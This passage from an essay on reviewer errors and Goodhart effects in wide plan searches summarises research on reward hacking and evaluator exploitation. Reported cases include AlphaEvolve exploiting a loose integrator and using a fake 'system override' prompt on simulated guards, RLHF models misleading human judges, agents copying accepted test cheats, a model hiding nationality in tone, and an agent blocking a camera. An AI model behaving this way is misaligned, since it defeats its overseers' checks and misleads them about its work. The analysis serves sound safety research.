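A planner that ranks plans by their results will tend to avoid bad ones, even if the reviewer approves them. Suppose it ranks plans for the wells by the years of water they provide per dollar. Over 20 years, a $10 million plan with maintenance provides 2 years of water per million dollars. An $8 million plan without maintenance provides only 0.375, because the pumps stop after three years. The planner therefore puts the second plan far down its list, and it doesn't matter that the reviewer missed the lack of maintenance.

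Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment have disagreed about how far this solves the problem. One side argues that the danger comes from designing an agent whose main aim is to get high evaluations for its plans. Such an agent has a reason to search for plans that fool the evaluator, even if the evaluator is only a formula inside its own planning process. Making the task simpler doesn't help, since a convincing report about working pumps earns the same rating as working pumps. An agent that wants the pumps to work gains nothing from such a report. It may still misjudge a plan, but it doesn't search for plans that it will misjudge. If it understands its own thinking well enough, it will also avoid search methods that tend to turn up such plans, because those methods lead to fewer working pumps.

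This argument doesn't apply to every use of evaluations. Someone who compares five designs for a well and picks the one that seems best wants a good well, not the highest possible evaluation. On this view, the agent's values don't have to be exactly right either. For example, a planner that looks 10 years ahead instead of 20 still pays for maintenance.

Critics reply that a capable agent strongly selects its plans by some criterion, which is dangerous whenever that criterion differs from what people wanted. The values that training produces can be wrong, just as an evaluator can. With the numbers above, a planner that looks less than 3.75 years ahead prefers the wells without maintenance because they save money. It isn't trying to fool anybody, but the district gets the same broken pumps as it would from a planner that deceived the reviewer. Even with no evaluator to fool, there is still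 a conflict between the planner and the people who tried to give it the right values.

Both sides accept that neither an evaluator nor an agent's values will be perfect, so much of the dispute is about which errors are easier to tolerate. Those who favour giving agents the right values argue that an evaluator has to be robust to every plan the agent can think of, while values only have to guide the agent well in the situations it meets. Their critics answer that an evaluator can have flaws too, as long as the agent can't find and exploit them. They add that a fair comparison has to include how the agent acquires the right values. For example, training a planner on a reviewer's verdicts may leave it valuing approval more than good results.

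Some critics also doubt that wanting to avoid mistakes is enough. People who sincerely seek the truth still persuade themselves of dangerous ideas, and an AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would come across many more such ideas. When the planner and reviewer both miss the same flaw, as happened with the arsenic in Bangladesh, the planner's good intentions won't lead it to avoid that flaw. If the flaw also makes a plan look cheaper or faster, the planner will tend to favour that plan.

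If a flaw is already known, a developer can test which kind of planner they have by telling it that the reviewer will no longer check for that flaw. For example, if the reviewer normally asks about maintenance, the developer can announce that these questions will stop and see whether the next plans still budget for maintenance. A cost-minimizing planner will drop it, while one that shares the reviewer's aims will keep it. But a cost-minimizing planner might also keep it if it recognizes the test.

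## Extremal Goodhart: plans unlike those on which the reviewer was tested

Most of the examples so far assumed that the reviewer has one false approval rate for all plans. In practice, that rate comes from testing the reviewer on particular plans, and may not hold for others. Suppose the reviewer of a district's water supply tests samples for bacteria and arsenic, which is enough to catch nearly every unsafe well. Then the planner proposes pumping water out of a flooded mine. This plan is far cheaper than the others because it needs no drilling, and the samples pass both tests. But the water contains cadmium, a toxic metal so rare in the district's wells that the reviewer doesn't test for it.

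### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimizing a measure breaks the statistical link between the measure and the goal. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together:

- Regressional: the measure contains random error, so choosing high values also selects for errors that make an option look better than it is.
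- Extremal: choosing extreme values leads to cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary ones.
- Causal: the people who use the measure act on it in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure, as when people breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

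The optimizer's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart, and the mine is an example of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms.

In one form, which they call model insufficiency, the formula used to link the measure to the goal is nearly right in the observed range and increasingly wrong outside it. Suppose the district's engineers have never worked with more than 200 wells at a time, and each well yielded about 10 cubic metres of water a day. The reviewer predicts a plan's daily output by multiplying the number of wells by 10. In fact, each well slightly lowers the water table for all the others, so with n wells, each yields 10 − 0.001n cubic metres a day. With 200 wells, the prediction is only 2% too high. With 5,000 wells, it is twice the true output, and any further wells reduce the total. A plan for 8,000 wells has a predicted output of 80,000 cubic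 metres a day but delivers 16,000, the same as 2,000 wells would.

The other form is a change in regime, where a formula that is accurate up to some boundary is wrong beyond it. In one of the paper's examples, wind speed varies with height differently within the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it. Someone who has learned only the pattern within that layer will make mistakes when choosing a height above it. A measuring instrument can also create a boundary. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the same reading can then accompany much more damage.

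The two forms need different tests. Careful measurements with 200 wells could reveal the missing 2%, and an engineer could use that figure to calculate what would happen with 8,000, but no number of tests on wells would reveal the cadmium in the mine.

Unlike the optimizer's curse, neither form requires random error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error to select for. But with normally distributed errors, a higher-rated plan is still better on average, whereas 8,000 wells deliver less water than 5,000. As with any blind spot, a second engineer with the same formula will make the same mistake. Shrinking the ratings doesn't help either if the size of the correction comes from ordinary plans, where the formula is almost perfect. Extremal errors are concentrated in one kind of plan, unlike heavy-tailed errors, which are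 equally likely for every plan, at least in the basic model. This makes extremal errors easy to correct once somebody knows which kind of plan it is.

### A clean audit of 300 plans

Suppose auditors pick 300 approved plans at random, study each thoroughly and find no bad ones. If 1% of approved plans were bad, the auditors would find none only 5% of the time. They can therefore be fairly confident that less than about 1% of plans drawn in the same way are bad.

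Now suppose that 1 approved plan in 10,000 uses mine water, and that the reviewer passes all such plans although all of them are bad. They are also cheaper than any other plan, and every other approved plan is good. The audit had only a 3% chance of including a mine plan. But a planner that picks the cheapest of N approved plans will choose a mine plan whenever there is one among them:

| Approved plans compared (N) | Chance that the cheapest is bad |
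|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

The auditors' conclusion is correct, since the share of approved plans that are bad is a hundredth of their limit. But it applies to a typical approved plan, and the planner doesn't choose a typical one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mine plan, the auditors would have to study about 30,000 plans.

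A clean audit of 300 plans therefore guarantees little about a planner that searches widely. If just under 1% of approved plans are actually bad and the planner prefers bad plans, its chance of choosing a bad one is already about 5% when it has five approved plans to choose from.

Auditing the planner's choices is more informative. If the planner made five separate searches through 10,000 approved plans each, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the five chosen plans was bad. But such an audit covers only searches of the same size. With 100 plans per search, the auditors would have only a 5% chance of seeing a bad choice, and they would learn little about searches through 10,000. Auditors also have to recognize flaws that the reviewer missed. Those who relied on the standard water tests of the 1970s, for example, would also have passed the tube-wells in Bangladesh.

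The example assumes that the plans the reviewer can't judge are also the ones with the best scores. There is some reason to expect this, since plans with extreme scores tend to be unusual and reviewers have little experience with unusual plans. But an unusual plan can also score well because it is a good idea, and then the reviewer's inexperience does no harm.

### Worlds that only look good

A thought experiment from 2014 applies this worry to the choice of a whole future. An AI system that secretly wants to do harm proposes possible future worlds, each with a reliable way of bringing it about. People inspect the worlds and decide which one to create. The system has to be honest about everything except its aim, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose. People judge a world by their values, the questions they think to ask and whatever they use to summarize what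 they see. These are all much simpler than a world, so the system has plenty of room to propose a "siren world", which satisfies every criterion but hides terrible suffering where nobody looks.

The argument also works without the AI system, because siren worlds are possible whether or not anybody designs them. Anyone who ranked all possible worlds by how well they passed inspection would therefore find siren worlds near the top.

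One objection is that being happy seems easier than pretending to be. A siren world needs both the misery and the means to conceal it, so good worlds should be far more common. The reply is that "marketing worlds" conceal nothing in particular but reach the top because they make the best impression. A world of human-looking puppets that do whatever makes the best impression will probably get a higher happiness rating than a world of free, happy people, since happy people don't spend all their time proving to observers that they are happy. Adding more inspections doesn't remove the problem, because the top-ranked world will then be the one that does best on all of them together, which still needn't be a good one.

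The marketing worlds argument applies most directly to a planner that aims for a high rating from the reviewer. But the siren worlds argument also applies to a planner that minimizes cost, because the mine plans are among the possible plans even if nobody is trying to poison the district.

### Stopping at an acceptable plan

Widening a search raises the chance of finding a good world, but also the chance of finding a misleading one. A random thousand worlds would almost certainly include no siren or marketing world, but they would probably include no good one either. Finding a good one might take at least a trillion. Suppose that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is misleading. A search through 10¹⁰² worlds would then find about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no misleading one. Nobody knows the true numbers, though, and if misleading worlds were as common as acceptable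 ones, any search wide enough to find an acceptable world would probably find a misleading one too.

Another option is to consider only the futures that a few real decisions could lead to. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 34 million futures, which are probably too few to include a misleading one by chance. They are also much more likely to include an acceptable future than 34 million random worlds. But this protection fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI system that searches for the future that makes the best impression.

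A third option is for people to decide what counts as acceptable and take the first world that qualifies, rather than ranking worlds. For a single problem, this means using the planner that carries out the first approved plan. That planner's risk doesn't grow with the length of the search, and in the mine example it stays at 0.01%.

Stopping at the first acceptable plan is safe only if fairly ordinary plans can qualify. If the planner takes the first plan from the cheapest half of approved plans, the chance that the chosen plan uses mine water is 0.02%. If it takes the first from the cheapest 1%, the chance is 1%. If it requires a price that only one approved plan in 5,000 meets, the chance is 50%.

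### Whether a narrower search has better odds

Even one misleading world would come out on top, so the aim of a narrower search is to include few enough worlds that probably none is misleading. This doesn't require a smaller proportion of misleading worlds, which a critic of the thought experiment rightly doubted a narrower search would contain. A random thousand worlds contain, on average, the same proportion as a random billion. In the mine example, 0.01% of the approved plans use mine water however many plans are searched, but the chance of choosing one rises from 1% with 100 plans to 63% with 10,000.

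The critic found this helpful but objected that the best-looking world, though probably not the best, isn't necessarily worse than the average acceptable world. If looks and quality are unrelated among acceptable worlds, choosing the best-looking one is no worse than choosing at random. And because people pick criteria they expect to track quality, the best-looking world might well be better than average.

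Another participant suggested why it might be worse. Improving a world gets harder as it nears perfection, but exploiting a human bias stays about equally hard, so beyond some point the easiest way to raise the rating is to mislead the inspectors.

The critic also looked for assumptions that would support the conclusion, and one of them fits plan review well. Review can select plans in such a way that the most polished approved plans are worse, on average, than other approved ones. Suppose that quality and polish are unrelated among proposals, and that each is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The reviewer approves any plan whose quality and polish add up to at least 12. Approved plans then have an average quality of 7.3. But a plan with a polish of 10 needs a quality of only 2 to pass, so approved plans with that much polish have an average quality of 6. A planner that picks the most polished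 approved plan therefore does worse on average than one that picks an approved plan at random, though still better than it would without review, since the average proposal has a quality of 5.

 The critic is right that a wide search isn't harmful in itself. Its effect depends on how good the highest-scoring plans are.

### The reviewer's ROC curve

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for reviewers who score proposals and approve those that reach a passing mark. Raising the mark lowers the false approval rate α, but it also lowers τ, the chance that a good plan passes. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows α on the horizontal axis and τ on the vertical axis for every possible mark. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the mark is so high that nothing passes, and ends in the top right, where everything passes. The curve is a straight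 diagonal if the scores are unrelated to quality, and it starts out steep if the highest scores go almost entirely to good plans.

Dorner and colleagues compare two planners, one that takes the first proposal above a passing mark and one that takes the highest-scoring of N proposals. They prove that for any single problem, the accuracy of both depends only on the ROC curve and on b, the fraction of proposals that are bad. With two proposals, what matters is the area A under the curve:

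chance of a good plan = (1 − b)² + 2b(1 − b)A

If half of all proposals are bad and the area is 0.8, the chance is 65%. In a very long search, only the slope m at the very start of the curve matters:

chance of a good plan → (1 − b)m / ((1 − b)m + b)

If half of all proposals are bad, the chance approaches 90% when the slope is 9, 50% when it is 1, and 20% when it is 1/4. As before, the limit is the share of good plans among those with the very highest scores.

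The start of the curve has little effect on short searches, so their results are weak evidence about it. Suppose two reviewers score plans identically, except that one gives the top score to 1 in 10,000 bad plans. This makes the start of that reviewer's curve flat, but the flat part is too short to see on a graph and changes the area under the curve by at most 0.0001. A long enough search will still find one of the overrated plans and choose it.

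Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their proof covers any reviewer whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as the number of proposals grows, and any test that stops at some number of proposals. For each such reviewer and test, there is a second reviewer with practically the same test results whose accuracy approaches zero, and a third whose accuracy approaches 100%.

If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, a plan with a higher score is never more likely to be bad than one with a lower score. Searching longer then never makes the choice worse. But a short test can't show whether accuracy is about to level off or will keep rising to 100%. It also can't show that the curve is concave, because a mine plan, or any other rare plan that the reviewer overrates, would make the curve steeper where the test has no data.

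If the curve is concave, taking the first proposal above a suitable mark is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of proposals. In the limit, both planners reach the same accuracy. This agrees with the mine example, where a very demanding standard gave little protection.

In one experiment, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B answered a question from GSM8K 1,000 times, and several other models scored the answers. When the planner chose among up to three answers, its accuracy was almost the same with every reviewer, but the results diverged when it chose among more. On the whole GSM8K collection, two reviewers of different sizes also did equally well in short searches and noticeably differently in longer ones. The theorem shows that short tests can't rule out a far more extreme result, a collapse to zero, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

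### Scoring artefacts in drug discovery

The docking programs that chemists use to rank molecules provide a real case. The molecules come from catalogues of compounds that chemists could make, and nobody designed these compounds to get misleading scores. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined how the top scores change as these catalogues grow.

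They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of 100,000 to over a billion molecules. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in subset size. The very best score improved faster than the rest because faults in the program had inflated the scores of the molecules at the top. For one protein, these molecules were bent into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. For another, the program had used a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. In a search through 1.3 billion molecules, this error affected over 98% of the top 100. Beyond the top 100,000, such artefacts had almost disappeared.

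Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts, which are rare and concentrated at the top of the ranking, from the common, modest overestimates that occur throughout it because the program is only approximate. The common overestimates are like the errors behind the optimizer's curse. Chemists usually run control tests before a large search, but the artefacts are too rare to show up in them, just as the mine plans were too rare to show up in the audit. The artefacts also differ from protein to protein, so correcting one fault doesn't prevent others.

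In the paper's simple calculation, 0.001% of molecules are artefacts, and they outscore everything else. A catalogue of a million molecules then includes 10 artefacts, and a chemist who tests the top 100 molecules wastes a tenth of the tests. A catalogue of a billion includes 10,000 artefacts, and the chemist wastes all 100 tests. In simulations with less extreme assumptions about the artefacts' scores, artefacts still came to dominate the top ranks as the catalogue grew.

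The proposed remedy is to spread the tests over the ranking, with 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to rank one million. In simulations of the largest catalogues, this reduced the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It sacrifices little because many high-ranking molecules are about equally promising. For two of the proteins, earlier laboratory tests of about 500 molecules each had shown that the chance of binding rises with the score and then levels off. A planner could do something similar by picking at random from a broad top group, as a quantilizer does. Unlike a laboratory testing 100 molecules, though, a planner that carries out only one plan has no other picks to make up for a bad one.

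Larger catalogues are still worth searching. In the rough comparison from *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, only the larger of the two searches found any molecules that measurably activated or suppressed the protein. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other comparisons which also suggest that larger catalogues yield more molecules that bind, and ones that bind more strongly. It also notes that researchers typically focus on the top 0.01% or 0.001% of molecules. Out of a billion, that is 100,000 or 10,000 candidates, many more than the top 100. A wider search can therefore improve the top group as a whole even while making the few highest-ranked molecules useless.

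### Loose checks in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects such as dense packings or functions with special properties. A language model rewrites programs that look for these objects, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on them in several.

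On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve found a fault in the evaluator. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which calculates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. This works well for smooth functions, but a very irregular function can behave quite differently between those points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one whose score was impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues saw similar failures when the evaluator checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at certain points.

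This is extremal Goodhart, since the estimates were good for ordinary functions but the search for high scores led to unusual ones. The search was less blind than the one through the chemical catalogues, because the language model is given the earlier programs and can infer why some score better than others.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize in a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, played by cheap language models. It soon found questions that would always lead to the prize if the guards answered correctly, but the guards got confused, so it won only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then noted that it could attack the simulation instead of playing by its rules. Its final version told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and it won $110 every time. This is closer to the adversarial kind of Goodhart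 effect, because the system clearly identified a weakness and aimed for it.

One way to prevent such failures is to restrict the search to objects the evaluator can judge reliably. For the overlap problem, Georgiev and colleagues recommend allowing only functions made of a fixed number of flat steps. In a problem about cylinders that touch each other, they required the contacts to lie within a box, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise have scored well through rounding errors. Both restrictions depend on knowing where the evaluator fails, and both could exclude good solutions.

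Another way is to search with a fast check, then repeat the check exactly at the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for a limit on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. After the search, the researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and rounded every remaining approximation so that the rounding could only weaken the result. The final check prevents a false approval, but it doesn't redirect the search. If the fast check has a serious fault, the search may produce only solutions that fail the exact check, as it would have in the overlap problem. No exact check exists for most practical plans, including one for a water supply that has to stay safe for decades.

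## Planners trained on the reviewer's verdicts

The planners in the examples so far mostly don't learn from verdicts. But developers of AI systems often train a model on verdicts, adjusting it to produce more of what passed and less of what failed. The model then learns what the reviewer approves, including the bad plans the reviewer approves by mistake.

### Two rounds with the same reviewer

In the running example, the reviewer approves 792 of 900 good plans and 8 of 100 bad ones. Suppose training makes the planner draw its next 1,000 proposals from the same distribution as the approved plans. On average, 990 of them are good and 10 are bad, so one round of training cuts the share of bad proposals from 10% to 1%.

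The result of the second round depends on why the 8 bad plans passed. If the reviewer's errors were random, the reviewer again catches 92% of the bad plans, and the bad share among approved plans falls from 1% to 0.09%. If the reviewer has a blind spot, such as missing arsenic, all 10 bad plans in the new batch have that flaw, and all 10 pass. The false approval rate, α, has risen from 8% to 100% although the reviewer hasn't changed. The bad share among approved plans also rises slightly, to 1.1%, because the reviewer still rejects 12% of the good plans at random but none of the bad ones. The increase compounds, and by the 37th round half of the approved plans are bad.

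The bad share rises much faster if the planner trains only on the approved plans it chooses. Suppose it searches for plans for many districts, and each approved bad plan is ten times as likely to be chosen as each good one, as in the earlier example. The last column shows the bad share if the planner draws each new round of proposals in proportion to the plans it chose.

| Round | Bad share among approved plans, random errors | Bad share among approved plans, blind spot | Bad share among chosen plans, blind spot, training on favourites |
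|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 1.3% | 93% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 3.1% | practically 100% |

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study a common training method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. They derive a general condition under which training eliminates bad answers, which is that good answers pass more often than bad ones (τ > α). If good answers pass less often, bad answers come to dominate. As long as τ stays above α, the reviewer's errors slow learning but don't change the final result. When they trained a small model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the verdicts, accuracy rose or fell as the condition predicts.

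In the running example, τ is 88% and α is 8%, so the bad plans should disappear. But if the reviewer has a blind spot, the condition holds only in the first round, because α is 100% for the bad plans that remain after it. An average α measured before training is therefore not enough to predict how training will end. Training also removes a warning sign. The planner now gets its bad plans approved at the first attempt, so there is no longer a long run of rejections before a plan passes.

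A planner can't learn to exploit a reviewer's mistake that its proposals never trigger. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes AI judges that accept a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Training can reinforce such a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Likewise, a planner that never considers pumping water out of a flooded mine won't learn to propose it, even if the reviewer would approve the plan.

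### Training on a weak set of tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for this effect by training small language models on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. One version of each model was rewarded for programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other was rewarded for programs that passed about a hundred extra tests per task instead.

The original tests rewarded wrong programs. In one model's training runs, 2,821 programs passed them but failed the extra tests, and a detailed audit confirmed that about half of these were wrong. But over 400 training steps, the share of such programs stayed flat for two models and fell for a third. On new tasks, the first model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower when trained with the original tests than when trained with the extra ones.

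The untrained models had already been writing the same wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. The lack of growth probably comes from the tests, which pass a right program every time, so a wrong program that always passes has no advantage over it. The reviewer in the running example rejects some good plans at random, which gives an advantage to bad plans that it always approves. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

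Other kinds of error do more damage. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger make its progress stall or collapse. Errors tied to particular inputs, like those in Zhang's tests, either stay bounded or gradually reduce accuracy.

### Reusing one test set

A similar problem arises with test sets, the examples that data scientists set aside to measure a model's accuracy. If they fix k models in advance and test them all on the same n examples, the largest error among the k measured accuracies grows only like √(log k / n). If each model depends on the earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) expresses this as the number of examples needed to keep the error below a given level,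 which grows with the logarithm of k in the first case and in proportion to k in the second.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant in a machine learning competition could exploit this. The contestant has to guess hidden yes-or-no labels and submits k lists of random guesses. About half of the lists score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps these and combines them by majority vote, label by label. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, the expected scores are roughly:

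| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% |

Each of these entries would be right only half the time on new examples. To reach 61% by luck alone, the contestant would have to submit more than 10⁴⁰ random lists. The method only checks whether each score is above 50%, so yes-or-no verdicts would be enough.

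The comparison applies to review because a test set's accidental errors are the same every time, like those of a reviewer with blind spots. A planner that adapts its proposals to earlier verdicts can find such errors far sooner than one working through a fixed list. However, the table is close to a worst case. Blum and Hardt found little of this overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real competition, although Dwork and colleagues report that it is often significant in competitions of the same kind.

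One remedy is to reveal less. Blum and Hardt's algorithm announces a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. This keeps the error of the published best score to about (log k / n)^(1/3) at most, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain why revealing less works in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). After k yes-or-no answers, an analyst with a fixed strategy could make at most 2^k different next proposals, so the chance that the next one fools the test is at most 2^k times the chance for any proposal fixed in advance. If a proposal fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the test, the next proposal's chance is at most about 0.1% after 10 answers, but after 20 the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

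These methods protect only against chance variation in a particular sample. They ensure that a test result is close to what a much larger sample of the same kind would show, which doesn't help against a blind spot.

### People as reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human reviewers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's ratings, then trains a language model to get high ratings from the reward model. Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

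For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an answer or program came from before or after the training.

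| Task and source of the reward | α before training | α after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their output more often. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the approvals. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Its code was also harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests more. The model learned from a simpler stand-in rather than from the people in the study, and the mistakes that fooled the stand-in also fooled them.

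Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that this would happen in normal training. They found that the training code cut off the texts so early that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the texts. A reviewer without the relevant text passes right and wrong answers about equally often, so training does little to favour the right ones and mostly rewards sounding convincing. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were intentional and imitated people who have no time to read everything.

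Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on questions with the general reward model, using full texts, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human reviewers, so it's unclear how often people would have approved the new model's mistakes. The two studies are compatible if training mostly teaches a model to be right when it can find right answers and the reviewer can recognize them, and to be persuasive otherwise.

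*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher ratings alongside more misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating. But on a test about marketing products, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. The study measured how often such language occurred, which doesn't give a value for α.

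### AI models as reviewers

Most of the newer experiments use AI reviewers. In a 2026 study by Zhou, summarized in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge with no answer key approved more and more answers from models trained on school mathematics, while the models' accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted the same errors. Zhang adds that Zhou got the same inflated pass rate without training, by choosing the best-rated of N answers. In this study, training seems to have made permanent the inflation that choosing by rating already produces.

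A better reviewer reduces the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that models learned to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones from the same family. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI reviewers that checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker reviewer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger reviewer was still improving at the end. Even then, the panel rejected a considerable part of what the stronger reviewer newly credited during training.

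### Copying an accepted cheat

AI agents can also learn from verdicts without training, by reading a record of earlier ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an automated check gave a false approval whenever it accepted such code. Agents working in teams could see their teammates' earlier code, labelled with whether the check had accepted it.

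Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was enough to raise the rate sharply. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents can also learn from rejected plans. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In ordinary training, a rejection makes the model less likely to repeat a plan, but a rejected plan in a shared record still shows other agents how to carry it out. According to Vaid, an accepted cheat may serve as both permission and demonstration.

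The habit partly carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen the cheat, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a faulty test. The rates therefore show how a cheat spreads once an agent has found it, not how often this happens in practice.

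### Rewarding each step

Some of these problems arise because training rewards final results. Suppose a planner designs the inspections for the district's wells, then builds the wells, and is rewarded if they pass. It can learn to schedule every inspection for the first year, which lets it save money on maintenance without failing an inspection. The schedule and the skipped maintenance earn the reward only together.

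Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to reward each step separately:

- Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the reviewer's estimate of how much it will help later

With MONA, the reviewer judges the inspection schedule when the planner proposes it, and money saved later doesn't count towards the planner's reward. The planner then gains from scheduling all inspections in the first year only if the reviewer considers that a good schedule.

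Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well in training and badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but better on the hidden tests.

In the second, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the rewritten version became more critical. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.

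The third was a simple simulation in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The method works only if the reviewer's estimate doesn't depend on the actual results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also rated each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the model again learned to convey nationality through tone. A reviewer of wells would therefore have to rate each step without waiting to see whether the pumps last, which makes it harder to notice if the reviewer overlooks maintenance.

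One drawback of MONA is that the planner won't learn excellent strategies that the reviewer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They recommend the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate reliably, but didn't consider it necessary for the systems of early 2025.

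MONA does not remove errors within a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. The planner still gains by making a step look better to the reviewer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the reviewer to judge accurately, but a missing arsenic test is easy to overlook in a step of any size. Each plan in the 1,000-plan example is a single step, so MONA would not change any number in the table.

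## Whether review can be strengthened as fast as search

In most of the examples so far, the reviewer stays the same while the planner searches more widely. People can also improve the review, but the argument's fifth premise is that they can't do so fast enough. How much better the review must get depends on what the planner prefers, and the effort this takes depends mostly on whether the reviewer's errors are random or come from blind spots. N is again the number of approved plans.

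### How low the false approval rate must go

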